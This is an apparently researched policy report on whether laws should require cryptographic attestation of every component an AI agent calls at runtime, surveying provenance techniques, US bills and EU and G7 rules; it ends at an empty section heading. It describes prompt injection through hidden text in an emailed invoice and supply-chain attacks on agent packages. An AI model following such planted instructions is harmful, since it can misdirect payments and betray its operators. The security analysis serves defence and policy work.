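# Should regulators require attestation of every component an AI agent invokes at runtime?

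## What an agent invokes and what attestation can prove

An AI agent is a system in which an AI model chooses and carries out actions through software, with limited human direction. Besides returning text like a chatbot, an agent can search a mailbox, run code or order a delivery. To do so, it relies on components made by other people, including models, tools, software packages, data sources and sometimes other agents. The agent's operator (the business or person that runs it) may never have examined some of them. Attestation means showing where a component came from and whether anyone has altered it since, and software engineers have methods for doing this. A component mandate would legally require attestation of every component an agent invokes at runtime. No law that broad appears to be in force, though narrower ones exist. The effect of a mandate would depend on what happens when an agent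 invokes a component and how much an attestation can prove.

### How an agent picks its components

Suppose an employee in the accounts office of a small firm asks an AI agent to pay the invoice that a packaging supplier emailed this week. The agent has two main parts, an ordinary program on the firm's computer and a hosted model, which runs on its provider's machines. The program reaches the model over the internet.

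The program sends the model the request and descriptions of the available tools. The model replies with an instruction to search the mailbox, which the program passes to an MCP server, a program that offers tools or data to agents through the Model Context Protocol, a common connection standard. The server returns the email with a PDF attached, and the program forwards it to the model. The model requests a PDF reader, but the program has none, so the program downloads a software package and runs it. The extracted text contains an amount and a bank account number that differs from the one on file, so the model has the program open the supplier's web page, which lists the new account. The model then has the program enter a payment with a payment service for the employee to approve. Finally, the model writes the employee a two-line report.

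That makes nine calls to five components: five to the model, and one each to the mail server, the PDF package, the web page and the payment service. The operator chose the model, the mail server and the payment service before the agent started. The agent added the PDF package and the web page during the run because of what the email contained. With another invoice, the agent might need neither, or might need a currency converter.

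The tools offered by the mail server can also change. Under the protocol's rules in Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), a server answers a listing request with the tools it offers at that moment. A mail server that offered three tools on Monday may offer five on Friday, including one that nobody at the firm has seen before. The model itself may discover and call tools according to its reading of the context. A tool's name may not identify it uniquely, since two servers can use the same name, and the program must treat a tool's notes about its own behaviour as untrusted unless it trusts the server. The specification recommends, but does not require, that a person be able to refuse a call. The protocol is widely used, and when it released the July 2026 version, Model Context Protocol (2026) reported close to half a billion downloads a month of its main development kits.

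An agent can also load a skill, a package of instructions, sometimes with code, for a particular kind of task. *Harnessing Agent Skills* (Xia, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes one that would suit the invoice agent, a PDF-processing skill from the AI company Anthropic. It contains a main instruction file, a second file about forms and some helper scripts. The agent reads the main file and opens the second only if the task calls for it. *AgentFlow* (2026), a paper on analysing agent programs before they run, describes more generally how agents can discover, install, configure and invoke third-party tools, servers and skills in the middle of a job.

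### Hashes, signatures and provenance records

If an agent has just downloaded the PDF package, most ways of checking that it is the right file start with a hash. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, 256 bits for the widely used SHA-256. The same file always produces the same string, changing even one character produces a different one, and a good hash function leaves no practical way to build a second file that matches a given string. The publisher posts the package's hash, and the agent's program computes the hash of the file it received and compares the two. A match shows integrity, meaning that the file has not changed since the posted hash was computed. It does not show who posted the hash, and an attacker who can replace a file on a website can often replace the hash beside it.

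A digital signature closes part of that gap. The publisher holds two linked keys, one private and one public. It computes the hash of the package and combines it with the private key to produce the signature. Anyone with the public key can then check that the signature matches both the file and the key. According to *Digital Signatures*, a page from the US standards institute NIST, a signature assures the recipient that the claimed signatory signed the information and that nobody modified it afterwards. NIST's formal standard, *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)*, adds that the recipient can use the signature to demonstrate to a third party, such as a regulator, that the signatory made it. The weak points are in how keys are handled rather than in the mathematics. A thief with the private key can sign anything, and the public key helps only someone who knows whose it is.

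Provenance is the record of who made a component, from what and how. The NIST glossary defines it more broadly, to include ownership, location and later changes. For software, much of the detail comes from SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), an industry-consensus specification in which a provenance record covers where, when and how a piece of software was produced. A build platform, the service that turns source code into a finished package, fetches the code from a named repository and builds it. It then records the repository, the exact version of the code and the hash of the package, and signs that record with its own key. The agent's program checks the signature, checks that the hash matches the file it has, and compares the repository and the platform with the ones it expected.

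Build provenance catches tampering that a hash alone would miss. If someone steals a maintainer's upload password and publishes a doctored package, the package will have no proper provenance record because the official build platform never built it. Provenance also reduces how many people must be trusted. Under SLSA's reasoning, people can do the slow, expensive work of examining a few build platforms closely, then let machines verify everything those platforms produce, instead of relying on many thousands of developers with upload rights.

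### Three things called attestation

People use the one word for three acts, and different parties stand behind each.

Self-attestation is a producer's signed declaration that it followed certain practices, backed by law rather than cryptography. The US government wrote such a form for its software suppliers, and GSA's version is the *Secure Software Development Attestation* (2024). The chief executive or an authorised employee declares, "to the best of my knowledge", that the company follows practices such as building its software in secure environments and checking it for vulnerabilities. A wilfully false declaration may be a crime. The signatory vouches for a way of working, not for any particular file. The form does not cover third-party components inside the product, although the producer does declare that it takes steps to manage the risks they bring. The declaration stays binding for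 future versions until the producer gives notice that its practices have changed. The official estimate for completing the form was 3 hours and 20 minutes. If the company behind the payment service had signed one, the invoice agent could confirm only that the form was on file.

A cryptographic attestation is a signed statement about a component, such as which build process produced it. The provenance record for the PDF package is an example. The holder of the signing key, usually a build platform or a publisher, vouches for the statement, which covers a single file identified by its hash. A program can check the statement during a job without a human reading it.

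Remote attestation is hardware-signed evidence from which a distant party can work out which software a machine is running. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, sets out the standard vocabulary. An "attester", such as the computer running the mail server, produces evidence about itself. A "verifier" compares that evidence with known-good values, and a "relying party", here the firm with the invoice agent, decides what to do with the result. The chip's manufacturer typically vouches that the hardware can be relied on to report accurately, so the whole arrangement depends on trusting the manufacturer. The evidence can cover firmware, operating system, application code and security settings, according to *SEAT Use Cases* (2026), a draft from the IETF, the internet's main standards body. One use described in *RATS Architecture* is a bank that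 refuses to transact with a system not known to be in a good state.

Runtime attestation means checking cryptographic or hardware evidence when the agent calls a component, not only when someone builds or installs the system.

### Inventories and evidence

Much existing policy concerns lists of components. A software bill of materials, or SBOM, is a machine-readable list of the parts in a piece of software, and an AIBOM extends the list to models, datasets and other parts particular to AI systems. SLSA compares the SBOM to a food ingredient label, which hygiene rules and tamper-proof seals make believable. An inventory of the invoice agent would list "PDF reader, version 4.2", and an attestation would be the evidence that the file on the disk really is version 4.2 and came from the expected source.

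The border between them is a little blurred in practice. In *Driving AI Transparency*, a policy memo for the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, Friedman and Leiserson (2026) want each model and dataset in an AIBOM to carry an "integrity reference", meaning a hash or equivalent. Anyone can also sign an inventory. But Safronov, McCaigue and colleagues found in *TAIBOM* that the common formats do not tie AI parts cryptographically to their descriptions, so a reader cannot verify that a model is still the one on the list. Their design signs a hash of each dataset, each piece of code, the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and the configuration, and links them in a chain. They caution that "trusted" in their sense does not mean secure, because the chain is only as reliable as the dataset providers and the people who look after the signing keys.

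Inventories also suit agents poorly because they describe a system at one point in time. If the firm had drawn one up when it installed the invoice agent, it would list only three of the five components. Friedman and Leiserson accept that an AIBOM can show what a system is built from but cannot fully capture the system's state at a particular moment. An accident investigator would want a record of the run itself. Xia and colleagues draw a related distinction for skills, between an inventory of those available and run-specific provenance, which records those that took part in a given run.

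Inventories do have one advantage, which is that they can record which facts are missing. Friedman and Leiserson want producers to enter these as "known unknowns", and they expect many, because the largest model providers treat their training data as a trade secret. A check at the moment of a call has less room for missing facts, because the evidence either arrives and passes or the check fails.

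### What attestation would show about the invoice agent

Suppose that everyone in a position to attest one of the five components did so, and did it properly.

| Component | Who could attest it | What a valid attestation would show | What it would leave unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted model | The provider, which alone holds the weights; hardware in its data centre could add evidence | The provider vouches that a stated model version answered; with hardware evidence, that the machine loaded weights with a given hash | What data went into training; whether the model will choose the right account or obey a planted instruction |
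| MCP server for mail | The publisher, for the code; the host's hardware, for the running machine | The code matches a known build, and the machine is running that build | Whether its tool descriptions are accurate; whether the emails it passes on are honest |
| PDF package | The build platform or the maintainer | The file came unchanged from a named source repository | Bugs; a malicious maintainer; the state of the other packages it loads |
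| Supplier's web page | The supplier, if it signed its pages; otherwise only the site's security certificate | The text came from the supplier's domain and did not change on the way | Whether the bank details are right; whether an intruder has edited the site |
| Payment service | The company that runs it, and its hardware | The agent has reached the genuine service, running an approved build | Whether this payee should get the money |

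The PDF package has the best evidence in the table because the program holds the file and can compute its hash. The program can't do this for a hosted model, which never leaves the provider's machines. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) proposes an "Agent Bill of Materials" with an entry for the model, but acknowledges that for closed models the entry relies on trust in the provider's attestation rather than a direct hash check. A model card, the fact sheet that many providers publish, doesn't help much. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) note in *AI Identity* that it gives no cryptographic guarantee that the deployed model matches the description. They make a similar point about the short-lived credentials that cloud services present to one another, which authenticate the container but not its content.

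Evidence about code covers only part of how the mail server affects the agent. *MCP Pitfall Lab* (2026), a study of developers' security mistakes, treats a third-party server as more than an installed package because its tool names, descriptions and parameter formats directly affect what the agent plans and calls. A signature can show that a description came from the publisher, but judging whether the description is fair requires human review.

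The last column shows how money can still be stolen. If a fraudster has broken into both the supplier's mailbox and its website, the genuine PDF package will extract a false account number, the genuine web page will confirm it, and all five attestations will pass. The fraudster could also hide text in the invoice that the agent mistakes for instructions, an attack called prompt injection. Model Context Protocol (2026) acknowledged on the project's blog in March that models cannot reliably tell such text from the user's own instructions. Attestation is still useful, but only for ruling out substituted packages, impostor servers and quietly altered files.

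### The component mandate, word by word

The component mandate would require whoever operates an AI agent to obtain cryptographic or hardware-signed evidence of a component's origin and integrity each time the agent invokes it, check that evidence before relying on the component, and block the call if the evidence is missing or fails the check. A self-attestation form would not satisfy the mandate, because a form about working practices cannot identify the component the agent is about to use.

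The rule as it stands does not settle whose signature is good enough. A malicious publisher can validly sign a malicious package, and SLSA explicitly excludes producers who intend harm from its scope. Birkholz and colleagues distinguish trustworthiness, which is a quality of the other system, from trust, which is a decision the relying party makes about that system. A legislature could leave that decision to the operator, but then a careless operator could comply by accepting signatures from strangers. Or it could publish a list of acceptable signers, which is a much bigger undertaking than "require attestation" suggests.

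In short form, the mandate is to attest every component an agent invokes at runtime. Its meaning depends mostly on four of those words, each of which can be read leniently or strictly.

"Every component" could mean only the five that the invoice agent calls directly, or it could include everything those five depend on. The PDF package probably loads other packages, the mail server passes requests to a mail company, and the payment service has its own suppliers. Attestation of one component does not automatically cover its dependencies. Under SLSA, a package's level is independent of the levels of the packages it depends on, so a checker has to assess each one separately. Regulators who want to include dependencies have to say how far the requirement extends, but a rule limited to direct calls may leave much of the running code unchecked. Requiring attestation of every component also imposes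 the same duty on looking up the weather as on sending a payment, regardless of the stakes.

What the law covers in the example depends on how it defines "component". If the term means what an SBOM traditionally lists, the law covers the PDF package, plus the mail server if the firm installed that code itself. If it includes data sources, the law also covers the supplier's web page, and it is hard to see why it should exclude the emailed invoice. The Agent Bill of Materials goes further and lists the operator's standing instructions to the model and the contents of the agent's memory. Wider definitions cover more of what influences an agent, but also more things that nobody is in a position to attest, especially ordinary web pages.

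The word "invokes" is difficult because a component can influence an agent without being called. The Model Context Protocol has one request for listing tools and another for calling a tool. Suppose the mail server lists a dozen tools and the agent calls one. The model may have read all twelve descriptions by then, and a misleading one could have shaped its plan. An attestation duty that begins at the call comes too late to prevent this. If the duty begins at the listing, it also covers eleven tools the agent never used. Skills raise the reverse problem because, as Xia and colleagues observe, a record that an agent loaded a skill's files does not show that it followed them. Enforcing any reading of "invokes" would require good records of what took part in each run, and these seem incomplete. When Xia and colleagues mapped eight existing systems against their reference design, they rated 15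 responsibilities partial or unestablished, and 14 of those were in the layer that handles such evidence and the revisions that follow from it.

"Runtime" could mean once when the agent starts, once per component in each run, or at every call. For the invoice agent, checking each component once per run takes five checks, and checking every call takes nine. The argument for checking late is that things change after installation. Safronov and colleagues give the example of a component that is found to be compromised after it has been attested, so its attestation must be recalled. A check at installation would miss the recall. However, the protocol that connects many agents to their tools is moving towards reusing earlier answers. Its specification lets a program keep a copy of a server's tool list for a stated time, which is five minutes in its worked example. Since the July 2026 version, any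 request can also go to any copy of a server, so evidence about the machine that answered one call may not hold for the machine that answers the next. Friedman and Leiserson want governments to start asking for more transparency now, but they judge the techniques for managing supply chain risk during operation to be promising and still too immature to require for every kind of AI system.

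## What bills, laws and official guidance require so far

Lawmakers and security agencies have so far asked for less than attestation of every component an agent invokes at runtime. In the United States, most 2026 proposals concern which agents are running on a network and who is behind them. The G7's cybersecurity agencies and the European Union have worked on lists of what an AI system or a software product contains. Almost none of these texts applies when an agent calls a component, and those closest in substance to a runtime attestation mandate have the least legal force.

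### Identifying the agent and its operator

In June 2026 Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, proposed adding rules on AI agents to the National Defense Authorization Act, the yearly law that sets US military policy. The amendment called for a continuous inventory of agents, a list kept current as people start and stop them. In the earlier example, the firm's list would include the invoice agent but not the mail server or PDF package it uses.

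The clause most like the component mandate called for cryptographically verifiable provenance for whoever built or runs an agent. Someone checking the invoice agent could confirm from signatures that a named software company built it and that the firm operates it. This is full cryptographic attestation, but only of the agent's maker and operator. If a thief replaced the PDF package with a doctored copy, the agent's credentials would remain valid.

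A companion clause ruled out relying solely on self-attested identity. An agent can give any name when it contacts another company's system, so the receiving system could count that name as evidence but would need other evidence too. The clause would reach a component only when one agent hands part of a job to another. The second agent is then a component of the first, so checking who runs it is a check on a component. The amendment had no equivalent for tools, packages, models or data sources.

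The amendment also called for tamper-evident logs. Engineers often build these by putting a hash of the previous entry into each new one, so that if someone changes an old entry, it no longer matches the hash in the next. Such a log could show an investigator that the invoice agent downloaded a package and then submitted a payment, though it would not stop the download. If the entries included the package's hash, the log could also show which version the agent downloaded. The last part of the amendment concerned procurement rules, which bind suppliers through government contracts and do not apply to companies that sell nothing to the government.

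The text seems never to have come to a vote. The House Rules Committee allowed only the amendments printed in its own report, and none of the five by Gottheimer on the floor list in House Republican Cloakroom's *H.R. 8800* deals with agents. The House had passed the bill by 23 July (House Republicans, 2026). The remaining route was the final bill, which negotiators from both chambers write. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026), the two chambers were still reconciling their versions on 6 October. On 15 October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) still compared the House bill with a Senate committee's version.

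The House adopted one amendment about the origin of components, from Representative Begich of Alaska, although it was not written for AI. It would require certain critical defence contractors to report any hardware, software or firmware in their networks that a Chinese entity made or has links to. The report would be due within 72 hours of discovering the part, which may be long after the contractor began using it.

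In September, Gottheimer introduced a separate bill on agents, the Stop Rogue AI Act, with Mike Lawler, a New York Republican. Sabin (2026), in *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach*, reported that they were introducing it on Thursday 3 September, but Gottheimer's office, in *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (2026), dates the introduction to Wednesday 9 September. The sponsors may have shown the bill to the press before filing it, though neither source confirms this. IANS's *US lawmakers seek controls on rogue AI* (2026) was still reporting the introduction on 21 September. Sabin adds that AI bills have made little progress in this session of Congress.

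The bill would give NIST a year from enactment to write standards, guidelines and best practices for organisations that use agents. They would cover a continuous, machine-readable inventory, verification of who built and who operates each agent, real-time monitoring, and a way to refuse or revoke an agent's access at any time. Sabin also lists evaluation of agents' security and reliability, and tamper-proof logs of their actions. Much of the June amendment therefore survives, but as topics for NIST standards.

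Most organisations could ignore those standards, because the pressure to meet them comes through federal purchasing. The sponsors describe a requirement that federal agencies and contractors build the safeguards into how they buy and deploy agents, while Sabin describes a push for companies bidding on new federal contracts to meet the standards.

On a generous reading, two parts of the bill apply to components. Detecting prompt injection means examining the material an agent reads, and a power to deny an agent's "interactions" could include blocking its calls to an unverified tool. NIST could write a standard along those lines, but nothing in the sponsors' description directs it to, and the endorsements suggest a different emphasis. GoDaddy, which sells domain names, praised the prospect of knowing which agent is acting and who is responsible for it. Infoblox, which manages domain name systems,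 liked the idea of building agent discovery on that infrastructure. A directory of names can identify the company responsible for an agent, but it doesn't record the packages the agent downloads while running.

Two other bills are further from the mandate because they concern vendors and models, not the components an agent invokes. Senator Mark Warner's bill would have the Federal Trade Commission set up independent bodies to vet the companies that sell agents. A bill from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran would let the Department of Homeland Security order leading AI firms to slow or shut down models it considers too dangerous.

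### A parts list for defence contractors

*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Bynum, 2026), proposed by an Oregon Democrat on 25 June, has the broadest list of components among the American proposals. It would bar the Defense Department from signing, renewing or extending a contract for anything that uses AI unless the contractor first submits an "artificial intelligence functional bill of materials". The contractor would also have to be able to deliver an updated version within 48 hours of a request.

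If a defence contractor used the invoice agent, its list would include the hosted model, with supplier, lineage and an integrity reference, and a description of what the agent can read, write and execute. It would include the tool configurations of MCP servers, which the amendment names explicitly, and the payment service as an external interface. It would also cover third-party packages and their "nested transitive relationships", meaning the packages that those packages load. The supplier's web page arguably qualifies too, because the list covers data sources that a model accessed during production.

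The wording covers data sources a model "accessed", in the past tense, and much of the list would also record what had already been used. A contractor could add the PDF package the day after the agent ran it and still comply, and nobody would have to examine the package beforehand. The integrity references apply to models and datasets, while other parts could be identified by a cryptographic hash or another accepted identifier. The amendment mentions digital signing in the provision on how the department should store the lists, so the signatures would protect the lists, not the components in them.

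A complete list of data sources for an agent that reads the open web might grow by hundreds of entries a day, and the amendment sets no threshold for leaving out minor sources. But it would require the Defense Secretary to report within a year on the feasibility and cost of writing AI inventories into the department's software-buying rules.

Bynum's text is also missing from the House floor list. According to Biometric Update's *Congress charts diverging paths on AI in FY 2026 defense bills*, the House draft of the previous year's defence bill already included an SBOM requirement for all AI systems the military uses.

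Besides the executive orders and budget-office memoranda on federal software purchasing, the United States already has binding rules on parts lists for a few kinds of product. Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026), a law firm's analysis, describes two. Since March 2023, makers of internet-connected medical devices have had to submit an SBOM when they seek approval, and the Food and Drug Administration may refuse an application if the SBOM is deficient. For connected cars, the Commerce Department first proposed that manufacturers and importers file an SBOM or its hardware equivalent every year. After companies objected that the information was sensitive, it instead required them to certify that they had examined their supply chains and to provide documents on request. Both rules apply when a product is sold or imported, not at runtime.

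### The G7's SBOM for AI

The most detailed official account of what an AI inventory should contain is a set of minimum elements from the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group, which brings together the seven countries' cybersecurity agencies. The group worked on them with the European Commission from August 2025 to February 2026. France's agency, ANSSI, announced them on 13 May in *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026). The elements are voluntary and may change later.

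The list has 50 elements in seven clusters. One cluster describes the list itself, including its author, date, format and signature. The others cover the system as a whole, its models, datasets, infrastructure, security measures and performance indicators. Models and datasets account for 23 of the 50 elements, including a model's training techniques and a dataset's statistical properties. This makes the list more useful for deciding whether to buy a model or for tracing a contaminated dataset than for finding out what an agent did on a given day.

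The elements cover tools only loosely. The system cluster has an entry for components, with "other software tools and components" among its examples. A separate entry for data flows gives external service interfaces, protocols for communication between agents, and web searches as examples. The infrastructure cluster mentions tools used by the AI system. The document does not name the Model Context Protocol. A thorough author could record the invoice agent's mail server in any of these places, but another could describe it in a single line about data flows, without a version number or publisher, and still have filled in the element.

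The elements include hashes only for models and datasets, so the mail server and the PDF package need none. When the list's author has no access to the model file, as with most hosted models, the hash value should read "unknown". The author's signature covers only the list itself. The elements give before, during and after the build as examples of stages at which someone might generate the list. Authors may use more specific labels, so a list made from a live run would be permissible, but the document gives no guidance on making one.

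The working group considered adding an element for a system's level of autonomy but decided against it. It accepted that the element could help people judge how much damage a compromise might do, particularly with agents, but thought countries might handle the question differently, including through safety rules. The omission matters for the component mandate because the danger of an unverified component depends largely on the autonomy of the system using it. An unverified weather tool can at worst mislead a reader when it feeds a chatbot, but it may lead to a payment when it feeds an agent that can spend money.

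The G7 guidance also states that an inventory does not secure a supply chain by itself and has to connect to vulnerability scanners, security advisories and similar tools. The guidance is voluntary, but Morgan Lewis expects its elements to appear in contracts, insurance questionnaires and procurement rules. A supplier may find a large customer's questionnaire about as binding as a statute.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

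The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, which is binding law, requires manufacturers to identify and document the components in their products. Part of this duty is to draw up a software bill of materials (SBOM) in a common machine-readable format that covers at least the top-level dependencies. Manufacturers don't have to publish the SBOM, but market surveillance authorities can request it. The act covers products with digital elements, which include most commercial software and connected devices, and treats open-source projects separately.

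Manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents since 11 September 2026, with an early warning due within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72. The SBOM duty and the rest of the Act apply from 11 December 2027, so for fifteen months manufacturers must report exploited vulnerabilities in their products without being required to keep the component list that would help find them.

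For the invoice agent, the duty would fall on the company that sells the agent program, whereas the component mandate would place it on the firm that runs the agent. The seller would list the packages that ship inside the program but not the PDF package, which the agent fetched later from somewhere else. The seller probably would not have to list the hosted model either. The Act treats remote processing as part of a product only if the manufacturer designed the remote software or took responsibility for its development, and the seller of an agent often rents its model from another company.

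A less discussed requirement of the Act comes closer to the component mandate. Where a manufacturer's risk assessment makes it relevant, the product must protect the integrity of data, commands, programs and configuration against changes the user has not authorised, and must report corruption. The manufacturer chooses the method. An agent program that silently ran an altered package might breach this requirement. But a malicious package that arrives unaltered from its publisher, at the request of an agent the user started, is hard to describe as an unauthorised change.

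### The AI Act's documentation and logs

The AI Act's relevant duties apply to high-risk systems, mainly those used in listed areas such as recruitment and credit scoring, and those that serve as safety parts of regulated products. Paying invoices is not a listed use. If the same firm used an agent to screen job applicants, the agent would normally be high-risk. Its provider (the company that developed it or put its name on it) would then have to prepare technical documentation before selling it and keep that documentation current.

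That documentation must describe how the system interacts, or can be used to interact, with outside hardware and software, including other AI systems. It must also cover any pre-trained systems or third-party tools used in development, and how the software components fit together. High-risk systems must also record events automatically throughout their lifetime, and providers and the organisations using the systems must generally keep the logs under their control for at least six months. The recorded events must serve purposes such as identifying risks. The Act lists minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, so it does not expressly require logging each tool call.

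Arguably, these duties together require an inventory of everything an agent connects to. A provider can't describe how its agent interacts with outside software without knowing which software that is. The Act also requires a risk management process covering foreseeable risks, and many of an agent's risks come from what its tools can do. If a high-risk system later changes in a way that the original assessment did not foresee, and the change affects its compliance, the provider may need a new assessment. If the recruitment agent started using a tool that searches candidates' social media, a provider that had not written down which tools it expected would have no baseline for deciding whether this was a foreseen use or a substantial modification. Morgan Lewis leans towards a similar reading, describing the Act as requiring "SBOM-type disclosures" from providers to the organisations that use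 high-risk systems.

The argument is persuasive for an agent with a fixed set of connections. It is weaker for one that finds tools as it works, because a provider could plausibly satisfy the text by describing a category, such as any MCP server that the customer's administrator approves. Even on the strong reading, the provider would have to list the recruitment agent's servers but not verify them on each call. The Act's cybersecurity article does require systems to resist attempts to exploit their weaknesses, and a regulator might one day treat attestation as a normal way to comply. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, a high-risk system that meets that law's essential requirements also counts, on certain conditions, as meeting this article.

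The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that an amendment in force since 27 July postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A European company selling a recruitment agent as packaged software would therefore come under the AI Act's documentation duty and the Cyber Resilience Act's SBOM duty within nine days of each other.

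Compared with the component mandate, these instruments differ most in when anyone has to act and what happens if they do not.

| Instrument | Who must act | What they list or verify | When | Consequence of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Component mandate (hypothetical) | Whoever operates the agent | Origin and integrity of each component | At each call | The agent cannot make the call |
| Gottheimer amendment (apparently no floor vote) | Suppliers, through procurement rules | Agents, their builders and operators, and logs of their actions | Continuously | Depends on procurement rules |
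| Stop Rogue AI Act (introduced) | Federal agencies and contractors; voluntary for most others | Much the same, under standards NIST would write | Continuously, once the standards exist | Possible loss of federal work |
| Bynum amendment (apparently no floor vote) | Defence contractors using AI | Models, packages, MCP tool configurations, data sources and hardware | Before a contract, then within 48 hours of a request | No contract |
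| G7 minimum elements (published) | Nobody is bound | Mostly models and datasets, with tools as examples | When the author issues or updates the list | None |
| Cyber Resilience Act (in force, SBOM duty from December 2027) | Manufacturers selling in the EU | At least the product's top-level dependencies | From the product's launch through its support period | Fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of world turnover |
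| AI Act (high-risk duties from December 2027) | Providers and users of high-risk systems | Interactions with outside software, and logs of events | Documentation before sale, logs during use | Fines of up to €15 million or 3% of world turnover |

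## Three positions on a mandate

Existing laws and proposals leave operators free to run components that nobody has checked. Some people want to make the check compulsory. Others think governments should first settle what a list of AI components has to contain. A third group opposes any general rule about components, and would either leave the matter to buyers or regulate what agents do. Many writers combine these views, and several sell products that would benefit from one answer or another.

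### Require verification

Vuksan (2026) writes in *Your AI agent is only as safe as the packages it downloads* that nearly all of this year's incidents with AI agents ran through the software supply chain, meaning that the agent's escape route, or the damage it did, passed through a package registry, a dependency or a model file. He was writing two weeks after NVIDIA launched its Open Agent Safety Platform on 28 September. One part of the platform runs each agent in a sandbox, an environment with limited access to everything else, and applies rules from outside the agent's process. Another part monitors the agent from separate hardware.

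Vuksan approves of the design, because nobody can secure an agent by asking it to behave. He objects that the rules cover only what an agent may do. A policy engine, the program that applies such rules, can permit the invoice agent to install a PDF reader from a public registry even if the reader has been doctored. He wants someone to inspect each file, whether a model, an archive or a program, at the boundary before it reaches the agent. He also finds private standards weak on this point. AIUC-1, a certification standard for AI agents, treats scanning model files for malicious code as a supplementary control, and its requirement to vet vendors extends only to the model provider.

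Vuksan has a commercial interest in the conclusion. He founded the security company ReversingLabs in 2009 and is its chief executive, according to eSecurity Planet's *Mario Vuksan* (2026). The company is a partner in NVIDIA's platform, and he describes inspection as the layer it contributes. It also markets its services by claiming that SBOMs, source scanners and questionnaires never inspect the software a supplier actually ships. He is open about the connection, and the argument about policy engines holds regardless of who makes it.

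His remedy differs from the component mandate, though, because inspection checks a file's contents rather than its origin. Inspection might catch a malicious package that its publisher had validly signed, and it would pass a harmless unsigned package that the mandate would reject. Inspection can also fail, as when a scanner missed malicious models because it could not open their archive format. A legislature persuaded by Vuksan would have to decide which of the two checks to require, or pay for both.

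The general case for a mandate starts with speed. Nesbitt (2026) observes in *package security defenses for ai agents* that agents inherit all the old problems of package security but find, install and spread packages faster than any human can review them. Nesbitt adds that the models cannot reliably tell a safe package from a malicious one. A careful programmer might look up a package's maintainer before installing it, but nobody does this during an agent's run.

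Most buyers can't do the job themselves either. The firm with the invoice agent has no access to the model's weights, probably no staff who could review the PDF package, and little leverage over the payment company. The number of available tools is also growing quickly. SecureWorld's *We Spent 15 Years Securing the Supply Chain* cites a census from early 2026 that indexed 17,468 MCP servers and rated only 12.9% of them "high trust". The census used its own scoring, but a small firm has no obvious way to produce better scores.

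Voluntary practice has also been slow to improve. SecureWorld notes that npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages, did not offer publishers two-factor login until 2017, seven years after its launch, and did not require it for top packages until 2022. Buyers who take precautions can still install malicious packages. *Unfinished Work in Package Security* (Nesbitt, 2026) describes a contributor to the developer tool Nx who installed a malicious package in May 2026, 77 minutes after its publication. The project had configured a rule against installing anything less than seven days old, but its version of the installer predated that setting and skipped the check. The attackers stole credentials, which contributed to a malicious release of an Nx product a week later. Nesbitt complains that too much of this work falls on each consumer separately, including checking whether a configured policy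 takes effect.

The Nx case also shows why a buyer's carelessness might justify a law, since the harm spread beyond the person who installed the package. A firm that weighs only its own losses will spend too little on checks that also protect its customers.

Zhou (2026), in *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*, gives the idea an exact technical form. Zhou, who works at the company Genupixel, would issue each agent a certificate containing the hash of a list. The list has an entry for every tool the agent may use, with the tool's identifier, version, code hash and permissions. When the agent asks for access to something sensitive, a verifier hashes the list of tools the agent has at that moment and grants access only if

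H(now) = H(certificate).

Adding, removing or altering any tool invalidates the certificate until an authorised person or organisation approves the new list. Zhou measured the basic verification at about 97 microseconds.

This would mean that downloading the PDF package cut off the invoice agent's access to the payment service until someone approved the package. Zhou intends that result. The paper calls the alternative "silent capability escalation", in which an agent gains new abilities while its credentials stay valid.

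The design is narrower than the component mandate in two respects. The certificate covers an agent's capabilities but not its context, meaning the conversation and the material the agent reads, so it excludes the supplier's web page and the emailed invoice. And when a tool's source code is not public, the entry holds a hash of the tool's published description (its name, version and interface). The company behind the payment service could completely rewrite its software without changing that hash. Zhou does not present the certificate as sufficient. Of the twelve attacks in the paper's threat model, six go undefended without it, and defending against others requires proof that the declared model did the work or tamper-evident records of what agents exchanged.

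Supporters with nothing to sell propose narrower measures, all well short of attesting every component at every call. Otsuka and colleagues describe an October 2025 addendum from Singapore's Cyber Security Agency that requires organisations to keep a registry of trusted agents and to authenticate agents with verifiable credentials. Like most of the American proposals, it covers agents but not their tools or packages. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026), a taxonomy of controls for machine identities, comes closer to component attestation, calling for verifiable provenance for the models and components that a business deploys, an AIBOM for every model, and hash checks on model parameters. Writing about defence software, a contributor to Just Security, an online journal of law and security policy, argues that ordinary supply-chain frameworks don't address who controls or influences the software.

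Whether an attestation mandate could work depends first on the evidence available. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026), a survey of hardware-protected computing for agents, found that neither the research literature nor regulatory guidance specifies a standard bundle of attestation evidence. Without one, each operator would have to decide what counts as proof, and component makers would face different demands from different customers.

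*Beyond Training* (2026) is more optimistic about a smaller step, having model providers sign each tool call their models make. Anthropic and Google's cloud service already offer this technique, and other vendors could adopt it within about six to twelve months if a regulator required it. The signature would show which model requested which tool, with which arguments. For the invoice agent, it would confirm that the hosted model requested a payment of a certain sum to a certain account, but it would not show whether the PDF package was genuine. Evidence that outsiders could verify for themselves would need further specification.

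The position also depends on the soundness of the verification system. Adebayo (2026), in *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers*, reported a flaw in the system that approved build services use to publish packages to npm. The exposed packages had 10 million downloads in total. An attacker who exploits such a flaw can publish through the approved channel and pass any check that looks only for that channel.

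### Agree on the inventory first

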